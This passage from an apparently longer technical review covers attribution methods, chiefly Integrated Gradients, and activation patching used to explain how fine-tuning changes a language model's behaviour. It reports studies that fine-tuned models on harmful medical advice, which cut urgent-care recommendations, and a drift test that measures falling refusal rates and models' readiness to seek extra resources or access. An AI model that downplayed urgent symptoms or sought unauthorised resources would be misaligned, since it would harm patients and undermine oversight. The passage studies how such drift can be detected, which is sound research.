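Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues used IG for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations as it generates text. They scored the tokens in each of 50 prompts and found the three that pushed the model most strongly towards the preferred answer. They then replaced those tokens with a baseline and recorded how the activations changed. They did the same with the three tokens that pushed most strongly towards the dispreferred answer. The steering vector is the main direction of the first set of changes minus that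 of the second.

To see whether IG was a good way of choosing the tokens, they repeated the procedure with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the steered model's accuracy, in percent, on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a supplied text (FaithEval):

| Method of choosing tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
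| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| Random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| IG | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

Steering with random tokens raised the average by 2.7 points, so part of the benefit comes from the steering procedure. Choosing the tokens with IG added about 7 points more. IG led SmoothGrad by only 1.6 points on average, and SmoothGrad did slightly better on FaithEval. Because the comparison used one model and no repeated runs, this lead is weak evidence that IG is better than SmoothGrad. IG's lead over the plain gradient is larger and appears on all three tests.

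Accuracy after steering is an indirect measure of token scores, because a steering vector can work well even if some of the chosen tokens were wrong. A second experiment tested the scores more directly by removing tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured the preferred answer more after the tokens with the most negative scores were removed, and less after those with the most positive scores were removed. The signs were therefore right on average. *Jacobian Scopes* could not check this because it used norms, which are never negative.

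Accuracy also depended on the target. When Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues scored single answers instead of the contrast between two answers, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 47.4 to 45.3 percent and Qwen's fell from 59.9 to 57.0 percent.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of *Jacobian Scopes*, because the two papers used different versions of IG. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues added up each token's scores, contrasted two answers and took only five steps. Their formula puts the first step at α = 0.2, so it leaves out the beginning of the path. This crude integral may have helped them by avoiding the region with the worst gradients. Rerunning their comparison with 5, 50 and 500 steps would test this. If accuracy fell as the integral improved, the useful part of the score would be coming from gradients near the real input.

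### Scores learned from deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2, an alternative to gradient scores, though they did not test IG. AT2 uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing a piece of text. It gives each attention head a coefficient, which it learns from experiments that hide random parts of the input. The researchers used 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After this training, AT2 could score new texts without further deletions.

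AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, against the L1 norm of the gradient, plain averages of the attention weights, and a separate set of deletions for each text. It consistently beat the gradient norm and did about as well as the separate deletions, which needed at least 32 runs per text. AT2 had an advantage over the gradient norm because both its training and the tests used deletions.

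One of the tests would suit IG well. The researchers hid random sets of words or sentences, added up the scores of those left visible, and checked whether higher sums went with higher probabilities for the answer. Signed IG scores can predict that hiding a misleading sentence will make an answer more likely, which a norm can't do. Running this test on IG would therefore be a better way to assess its value for generated text than another comparison of top-ranked words.

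AT2 needs separate coefficients for each model, so a difference in scores between two models could reflect how well each set of coefficients fits. Deleting the same sentence from both models' prompts and measuring the change in the probability of a fixed answer avoids this problem. It also takes less compute when there are only a handful of sentences to test.

### Time and memory

Each step of IG needs a forward pass to compute the target and a backward pass to compute its gradient. In one example in *Jacobian Scopes*, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, 20 steps take about 2 seconds and 500 steps take 48 seconds for one target.

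Total scores for a 15-token answer need only one gradient per integration step if the path keeps the answer tokens fixed. One forward pass then gives the log-probabilities of all 15 tokens, and one backward pass gives the gradient of their sum. Separate maps for each token need 15 gradients per step, so it makes sense to compute the total scores first and the separate maps only for tokens where the models disagree.

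Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues needed about 96 seconds to process 50 TruthfulQA prompts with five steps each, including the time to build the steering vectors. If IG took most of that time, 500 steps would take around three minutes per prompt. That is practical for studying a few dozen prompts in two models, but not for checking every answer a deployed model generates.

Memory is often the tighter limit. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and computing gradients also requires storing results from every layer. Captum's tutorial loads its Llama 2 model with 4-bit weights, which take a quarter of the space. Rounding the weights this way slightly changes the model and therefore its scores, so a fair comparison uses the same precision for both models.

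Layer Integrated Gradients is the only gradient method that Captum's language-model tools support, according to the tutorial. It works only with individual tokens, whereas the methods that replace text can treat "Palm Coast, FL" as one unit and swap it for "Seattle, WA". Such a swap keeps the prompt natural, but no IG baseline for an autoregressive model can do this. In the tutorial's example, IG ranks "lives" as the most important word in a description of Dave for the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The tutorial doesn't test whether replacing "lives" would change that continuation. The replacement methods also work on models with unreleased weights, while IG needs access to the gradients.

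### Following a prediction through the layers

IG-Lens applies the same mathematics to a different question, namely at which depth a model's answer becomes readable. It takes the internal vector at one position after several chosen layers and converts each vector into a probability for the predicted token, using the model's final normalisation and output matrix. The path runs from a baseline, the average vector over the text, through these vectors in order. By the fundamental theorem for line integrals, the IG score of each stretch is just the difference between the probabilities at its two ends:

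score of layer L = p(after layer L) − p(after the previous chosen layer)

The scores add up exactly to the total change in probability, and computing them requires no gradients. In the Vietnam example, the stretch of layers ending at layer 12 accounts for 0.96 of the probability of "capital". The figure for layer 12 covers all the layers below it, because 12 was the first layer in the chosen set. For "anoi", the largest share, 0.59, comes from the last stretch, ending at layer 16.

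A user could compare these scores between a reference model and an updated model to see whether fine-tuning made an answer readable earlier or later. The scores would not show which prompt words caused the change. They also leave out any effect a layer has through the attention and feed-forward blocks above it, as Nguyen acknowledges. The demonstration covers only one prompt, and the main test, whether disabling the highest-scoring layer lowers the probability, is planned but has not been run. Memory can also be a problem, because every point on the path requires a logit for each of about 128,000 tokens. At four bytes per logit, a thousand points take up about half a gigabyte.

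### How far the evidence reaches

Of the works covered here, only *Jacobian Scopes* and *GRAINS* compared IG's token scores with alternatives on generative language models. In both, IG's choices beat random ones on average, which supports using IG to find candidate words in open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The results don't support treating the exact scores as reliable, and applying either result to the much larger models now in use is an extrapolation. Neither work subtracted one model's scores from another's.

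Subtraction might remove some of the distortion from attention sinks, because two versions of a model are likely to share it. But even a small change in a large distortion can outweigh a real effect. Suppose the first token scores 10 in the reference model and 10.5 in the updated model, while "lovely" goes from 1.0 to 1.3. The first token has the larger difference, although its score rose by only 5 percent and the score for "lovely" rose by 30 percent. Repeating the calculation without the first tenth of the path would show how much of each difference comes from inputs close to zero. The scores would then add up to the change in the target over the rest of the path instead of the full change.

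## What has to be checked before a change in scores explains a change in behaviour?

Ciaperoni and colleagues subtracted one generative model's scores from another's and also measured the models' behaviour. Their medical-advice experiment is therefore a good test of how much a score difference explains and what other evidence is needed.

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on medical questions paired with harmful answers that played down symptoms and discouraged timely care. The detailed results are for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Of the 150 medical prompts, 93 described urgent situations. The researchers searched the answers to these for urgency phrases, allowing for negations, to count how often a model recommended urgent care.

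The reference model recommended urgent care for 27 of the 93 prompts (29.0 percent) and the updated model for 10 (10.8 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Three fine-tuning runs with different seeds all gave rates between 8.6 and 10.8 percent, so the change in behaviour is well established.

### What the scores for "mild" show

To look for a reason, the researchers applied IG with a zero baseline to each token of a model's response and combined the results into one score per prompt token. They show the scores for one prompt. "Headache" had the highest score in the updated model, but its score rose less than that of "mild", which rose the most in all three fine-tuning runs. The increase for "mild" fits the training data, since a model that has learned to play down symptoms might well rely on that word.

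The finding still covers only one prompt and one small model. The results for the three larger models cover internal states, patching and training examples, but not token scores. The zero baseline is also a doubtful choice for an autoregressive model.

The two maps may also have different targets, because the researchers appear to have scored the response that each model generated. This difference could account for some of the increase for "mild". A worked example earlier in the same paper avoids the problem by scoring both models on one fixed response that recommends immediate help.

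Above all, the experiment doesn't link the scores to the urgent-care rate. The rate covers 93 prompts and the map covers only one, so we can't tell whether the rate fell more for prompts that contain "mild". A direct test would be to replace that word wherever it occurs and recount both models' recommendations.

### A placebo for fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so a difference between the reference and updated models may have little to do with harmful advice. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore trained a placebo model from the same starting point with the same LoRA settings, but on correct medical advice. The placebo model recommended urgent care for 34 of the 93 prompts (36.6 percent). This was 25.8 percentage points higher than the updated model, a statistically significant difference, and 7.5 points higher than the reference model, which was not significant. The updated model's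 fall in recommendations therefore came from the harmful content rather than from medical fine-tuning in general.

The researchers used the placebo for behaviour and for patching, but they report no token scores for it. Their results therefore don't rule out another explanation for the score of "mild". Good medical advice also depends on how severe a symptom is, so training on correct answers could raise the score just as much.

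Another of their experiments shows how a placebo can change a conclusion. They added the clause "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The clause significantly increased urgent-care recommendations from the reference model, but the updated model's rate only rose from 2.2 to 3.2 percent. This doesn't show that harmful medical training made the model ignore warnings, because a placebo trained on creative writing didn't respond significantly either. The clause's effect on the two fine-tuned models differed by only 3.2 points, with an interval from −12.9 to 7.5 points, so the experiment neither demonstrates a sizeable effect of the medical training nor rules one out.

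Using correct medical advice as a placebo separates the effect of harmful answers from the effect of their medical subject. Using creative writing instead shows whether a change in scores is specific to medical training or also occurs after training on something else.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, goes further and uses the model trained on correct advice as the main reference. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B refused 87 percent of harmful requests. It refused 79 percent after training on correct advice and 62 percent after training on harmful advice. A comparison with the original model alone would blame the harmful answers for the whole fall of 25 points, although about a third of it also appeared with correct answers. (That third is within the noise of a test with 35 questions.)

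Kaplan also samples each model's answers twice and compares the two samples. On questions about whether a model would seek extra resources or access, the samples typically differed by about 3 points, so a smaller change between models would mean little.

The measured change in behaviour also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. When 75 percent of the training answers were harmful, the model's rate of aligned answers to these questions was 1.2 points below the placebo's with reasoning and 30.4 points below without it. Someone who tested only with reasoning on might dismiss a real score change because the behaviour seemed unchanged.

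### What activation patching adds

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as overwriting some of a network's activations with activations saved from another run, then observing the effect on the output. The two runs usually have different inputs. To compare two models, a researcher can keep the input fixed and take the activations from the other model. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls this cross-model activation patching.

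Ciaperoni and colleagues first compared the hidden states of the two 24-layer models and found the largest divergence at layer 22. They then replaced the state at that layer each time the model generated a token, and tried layer 3 as a control:

| Model that answers | Replaced state | Urgent-care rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Reference | None | 29.0% |
| Updated | None | 10.8% |
| Updated | Layer 22, from the reference model | 22.6% |
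| Updated | Layer 3, from the reference model | 7.5% |
| Reference | Layer 22, from the updated model | 10.8% |
| Placebo | None | 36.6% |
| Placebo | Layer 22, from the reference model | 28.0% |

The patch at layer 22 restored 11.8 (interval 2.2 to 20.4) of the 18.3 lost points. The patch did not raise the placebo's rate, so it doesn't simply make any model more cautious.

Patching at layer 22 gives limited information about where the harmful training had its effect. Only two of the updated model's layers process the state after the patch, so some recovery is likely wherever in the earlier layers the effect occurred. The control at layer 3 doesn't resolve this, because it leaves 21 updated layers in place. The researchers rejected the last layer for their larger models because patching there trivially reproduces the reference model's answers.

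Patching layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of 36 in Qwen3-4B moved both models' answers towards those of the reference model and brought their safety ratings close to its level. This is better evidence about location, since more than half of the updated layers still run after the patch. But *Weight Patching* notes that this kind of patching finds where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where training changed the weights.

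The two directions of patching also give different answers. Putting the reference state into the updated model raises the rate by 11.8 points, while putting the updated state into the reference model lowers it by 18.3. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace such gaps to an interaction between the patched part and the rest of the model. They study two inputs to one model, but the same arithmetic works for two models. Write Y(s, u) for the number of urgent-care recommendations when the layer-22 state comes from model s and the layers above it from model u:

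interaction = Y(ref, ref) − Y(ref, upd) − Y(upd, ref) + Y(upd, upd) = 27 − 21 − 10 + 10 = 6

The gap between the two directions of patching is about 6.5 points, or six prompts out of 93. With so few prompts it could be noise, but the direction can have a large effect elsewhere. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in GPT-2 medium by each direction of patching on a task about identifying names, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. Reporting both directions, as the medical experiment does, is safer.

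A patched model is also a hybrid that no one trained. In one case in *Represented but misread* (2026), a base model had a score of −0.48 after receiving internal states from its fine-tuned version, whose own score was −0.04. Patching had changed the base model's score by more than the difference between the two original models' scores.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that patching can show that a particular edit changes a particular measure on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the behaviour could be changed only by editing that part, or that the result holds for other prompts. Sarpong and Commey treat gradient-based token scores as weaker evidence, as associations relative to a chosen reference. In the medical experiment, the patch supports the claim that the states at layer 22 affect urgent-care advice.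 It provides no evidence for the claim about "mild", because it replaced the state regardless of the words in the prompt.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested IG scores with interventions. They studied how a suggestion that someone is in the wrong affects a model's reasoning about an ethical dilemma. They trained a small module to edit the model's internal state at each token, imitating the effect of adding or removing the suggestion, and used IG to give each edit a share of the credit for the module's success. They then switched off ten edits per text, one at a time, choosing the five with the largest scores and five at random.

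The median rank correlation between an edit's score and its measured effect was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Using only the size of the edit gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. IG was therefore useful for choosing which edits to test, but would have been a poor substitute for testing them. Many of the highest scores fell on spaces, line breaks and punctuation, which few people would have chosen to test from reading the text.

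### Why subtracting two explanations is not enough

Subtracting the reference model's scores shows what fine-tuning changed, but Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that this is not enough to explain a change in behaviour. The difference in scores may be unrelated to the change in behaviour, appear after any fine-tuning, or vanish with another seed. They propose ten requirements for explaining a change. For token scores, the most important are a shared way of measuring both models, a link to the behaviour, stability across seeds and paraphrases, a placebo, and an intervention that could prove the explanation wrong.

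They answer three objections. One is that testing behaviour is enough, since a count of urgent-care recommendations already shows the harm. They reply that a count can't identify a cause, guide a repair or anticipate the next failure. Their experiment supports the point about repair. Subtracting a direction from the state at layer 22 made the updated model's advice safer without retraining, and they could not have found that fix from a count. But they did not use an explanation to predict a later failure, so that part of their reply is untested.

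Explaining only the updated model can miss features that fine-tuning suppressed. This answers another objection, that existing methods for explaining a single model suffice. The researchers reply mainly with the "headache" example, but they have stronger evidence. They broke the hidden states at layer 22 into features with recognisable meanings and found the 20 that had changed the most. Eight of these had weakened, and none of the eight was among the updated model's 20 most active features, so looking only at those would have missed them.

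Researchers already compare models, but Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that they need a new framework because, without common criteria, comparisons can produce plausible but incompatible results. One can accept this argument without adopting all ten requirements. Shi and colleagues, for instance, report that two LoRA variants had word scores more similar to each other than to those of full fine-tuning (p < 0.001).

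That p-value comes from variation among 79 building regulations, so it supports a claim about these three trained models. A claim about the fine-tuning methods would need several runs of each, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Two full fine-tunes with different seeds might also have a similarity as low as the 0.29 found between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

### Measuring the change with Delta-Audit

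Hemmat and Fatemi designed *Delta-Audit* as a routine check on model updates. It summarises the score differences between two versions with several measures. Some can be calculated for the invented scores of "a slow but lovely film":

| Measure | Calculation | Film review |
|---|---|---:|
| Size | Sum of the absolute score differences | 3.2 |
| Rank overlap | Features in both top sets, divided by features in either | 1 (top two words) |
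| Distribution shift | Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' shares of absolute score | 0.16 |
| Conservation error | Average gap between the summed score differences and the change in output | – |
| Coupling | Correlation, across inputs, between the size of the score change and the size of the output change | – |

*Delta-Audit* uses the top ten features, while the table uses the top two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when both models divide their scores in the same proportions, and it is at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

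The rank overlap is 1 even though the score for "slow" went from −0.4 to 1.2, because "lovely" and "slow" have the two largest absolute scores in both classifiers. The distribution shift also does not depend on the signs of the scores. For text classifiers, a table of signed differences should accompany both measures.

Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 pairs of models, with three pairs from each of five classical families on each of three small datasets. They computed scores by occlusion, replacing one feature at a time with a typical value, and tested neither IG nor transformers. Random forests had the largest average change in scores (36.2) and an average coupling of 0.81. For logistic regression, the averages were 4.2 and 0.39. A large change in scores didn't always track the change in output. When a nearest-neighbour classifier for handwritten digits went from 5 neighbours to 10, the scores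 changed by 65.8 but the coupling was 0.28.

Five pairs had a rank overlap of 1 and a conservation error of 0, which Hemmat and Fatemi present as the correct response to cosmetic updates. These pairs seem to be the same model twice:

- Three change only the algorithm that searches for the nearest neighbours, which should find the same neighbours either way.
- One changes a setting of a support vector machine that takes the same value under both options once the features are standardised.
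- One changes how many features a random forest considers at each split, from the square root of the total to its base-2 logarithm. The Wine dataset has 13 features, and both rules round down to 3.

The results confirm that the software returns zero when nothing has changed, but they don't show that it can distinguish a harmless small update from a harmful one. The support vector machine pair also has a coupling of 0.96 on the Wine data, probably because of rounding errors. Coupling is a correlation, which ignores size, so it can be high even when both changes are negligible.

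The conservation error needs more care with IG. Let Δφᵢ(x) be the score difference for feature i and Δf(x) the updated model's output minus the reference model's, for a fixed class. *Delta-Audit* averages

|Σᵢ Δφᵢ(x) − Δf(x)|

over the inputs. By completeness, exact IG scores from a shared baseline x′ satisfy

Σᵢ Δφᵢ(x) = Δf(x) − Δf(x′)

and substituting this into the error leaves

|Σᵢ Δφᵢ(x) − Δf(x)| = |Δf(x′)|

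If the two classifiers' outputs differ by 0.7 for the film review and by 0.5 at the baseline, the score differences add up to 0.2, which is 0.5 less than the difference in outputs for the review. This error doesn't depend on the input, so with the same class and baseline it would be 0.5 for every other review too, however good or bad the individual scores are.

Hemmat and Fatemi recommend switching to a method such as IG when the error is high, but the measure no longer tests the scores after the switch. A user should add Δf(x′) back before taking the absolute value. This leaves the difference between the two models' convergence deltas, which measures numerical error.

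They also suggest thresholds, such as treating a distribution shift above 0.15 as risky when the coupling is low, but say that these are not universal. The film review's shift of 0.16 would be just above that threshold, but the shift between two runs of the same classifier might also exceed it, so a threshold for text should come from repeated runs.

### A comparison for the two film-review classifiers

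Suppose B is now a copy of classifier A that someone has trained further on festival reviews, with the embeddings frozen. B labels more reviews as positive, and its developer wants to know whether a change in how it uses particular words is responsible. The following procedure puts the cheap checks before the expensive ones:

1. Measure the change in behaviour, and set aside half of the reviews for the final test.
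2. Choose one target for both models, such as the positive logit minus the negative logit. Pass both models the same baseline and keep the special tokens in place.
3. Double the number of integration steps until the score differences stop changing. Check that the convergence delta of the difference is small compared with the changes of interest.
4. Repeat the calculation with another baseline, and list the words whose scores change in the same direction each time.
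5. Train several new festival copies of A with different seeds, and as many placebo copies on the same number of ordinary reviews. Score all of them. Choosing the words before training these copies prevents a lucky run from both suggesting a word and confirming it.
6. In the reviews set aside at the start, replace each listed word with an ordinary one and run every model on both versions.

The placebo determines what the comparison can support. Using ordinary reviews as the placebo tests whether festival reviews in general cause the change. To test whether the sentences with "slow" cause it, the placebo should be the same festival reviews without those sentences.

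The table gives invented results for two words, "slow" and "lovely", with four festival copies and four placebo copies. "Lovely" would already have dropped out at the fourth step, but the table includes its results for every check to show how each one works. A word's effect is the target with the word in place minus the target after replacing it ("slow" with "long", "lovely" with "recent"), averaged over reviews.

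| Check (invented numbers) | "slow" | "lovely" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score change from A, festival copies, mask baseline | 0.9 to 1.5 | −1.3 to −0.8 |
| Score change from A, festival copies, zero baseline | 0.8 to 1.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| Score change from A, placebo copies, mask baseline | −0.2 to 0.3 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Effect of the word in A | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average effect in the festival copies | 0.9 | 1.4 |
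| Average effect in the placebo copies | −0.2 | 1.5 |

With the mask baseline, the scores for both words change a lot, and each word's score changes in the same direction in all four festival copies. A developer who used only this baseline would report that B had started to rely on "slow" and had stopped relying on "lovely".

The claim about "lovely" fails because the word's score hardly changes with a zero baseline, the score falls just as far after training on ordinary reviews, and the word still raises the output about as much as it did in A. One possible cause of the drop in score is a shift in the models' output for a fully masked review.

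These checks support the claim about "slow". Every festival copy has a larger increase than every placebo copy, which would happen in only one of the 70 ways to divide the eight copies into two groups of four. Replacing the word also confirms the direction of the change, showing that "slow" lowers A's output by 0.3 and raises that of the festival copies by 0.9.

The developer still has to connect this to the labels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among 200 test reviews containing "slow", A labels 30 percent as positive and the festival copies label 55 percent. When "long" replaces "slow", the figures are 33 and 36 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 3, so the changed response to "slow" accounts for most of the gap in these reviews. If B also labels more reviews without "slow" as positive, that part of the change needs another explanation.

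If the replacement had not changed B's output, the result would have been harder to interpret, because a redundant word such as "unhurried" could have kept the output the same. In that case, the developer should replace both words and try a second substitute such as "quiet".

Patching could then show where in the network the response to "slow" changed. The developer would insert A's state into a festival copy only at the position of "slow", rather than across a whole layer, and would do this at several depths and in both directions. The same patch at the position of "film" would be the control. If only the patch at "slow" moves the output back towards A's, and does so at a layer well before the last, the changed response depends on what the earlier layers compute at that word.
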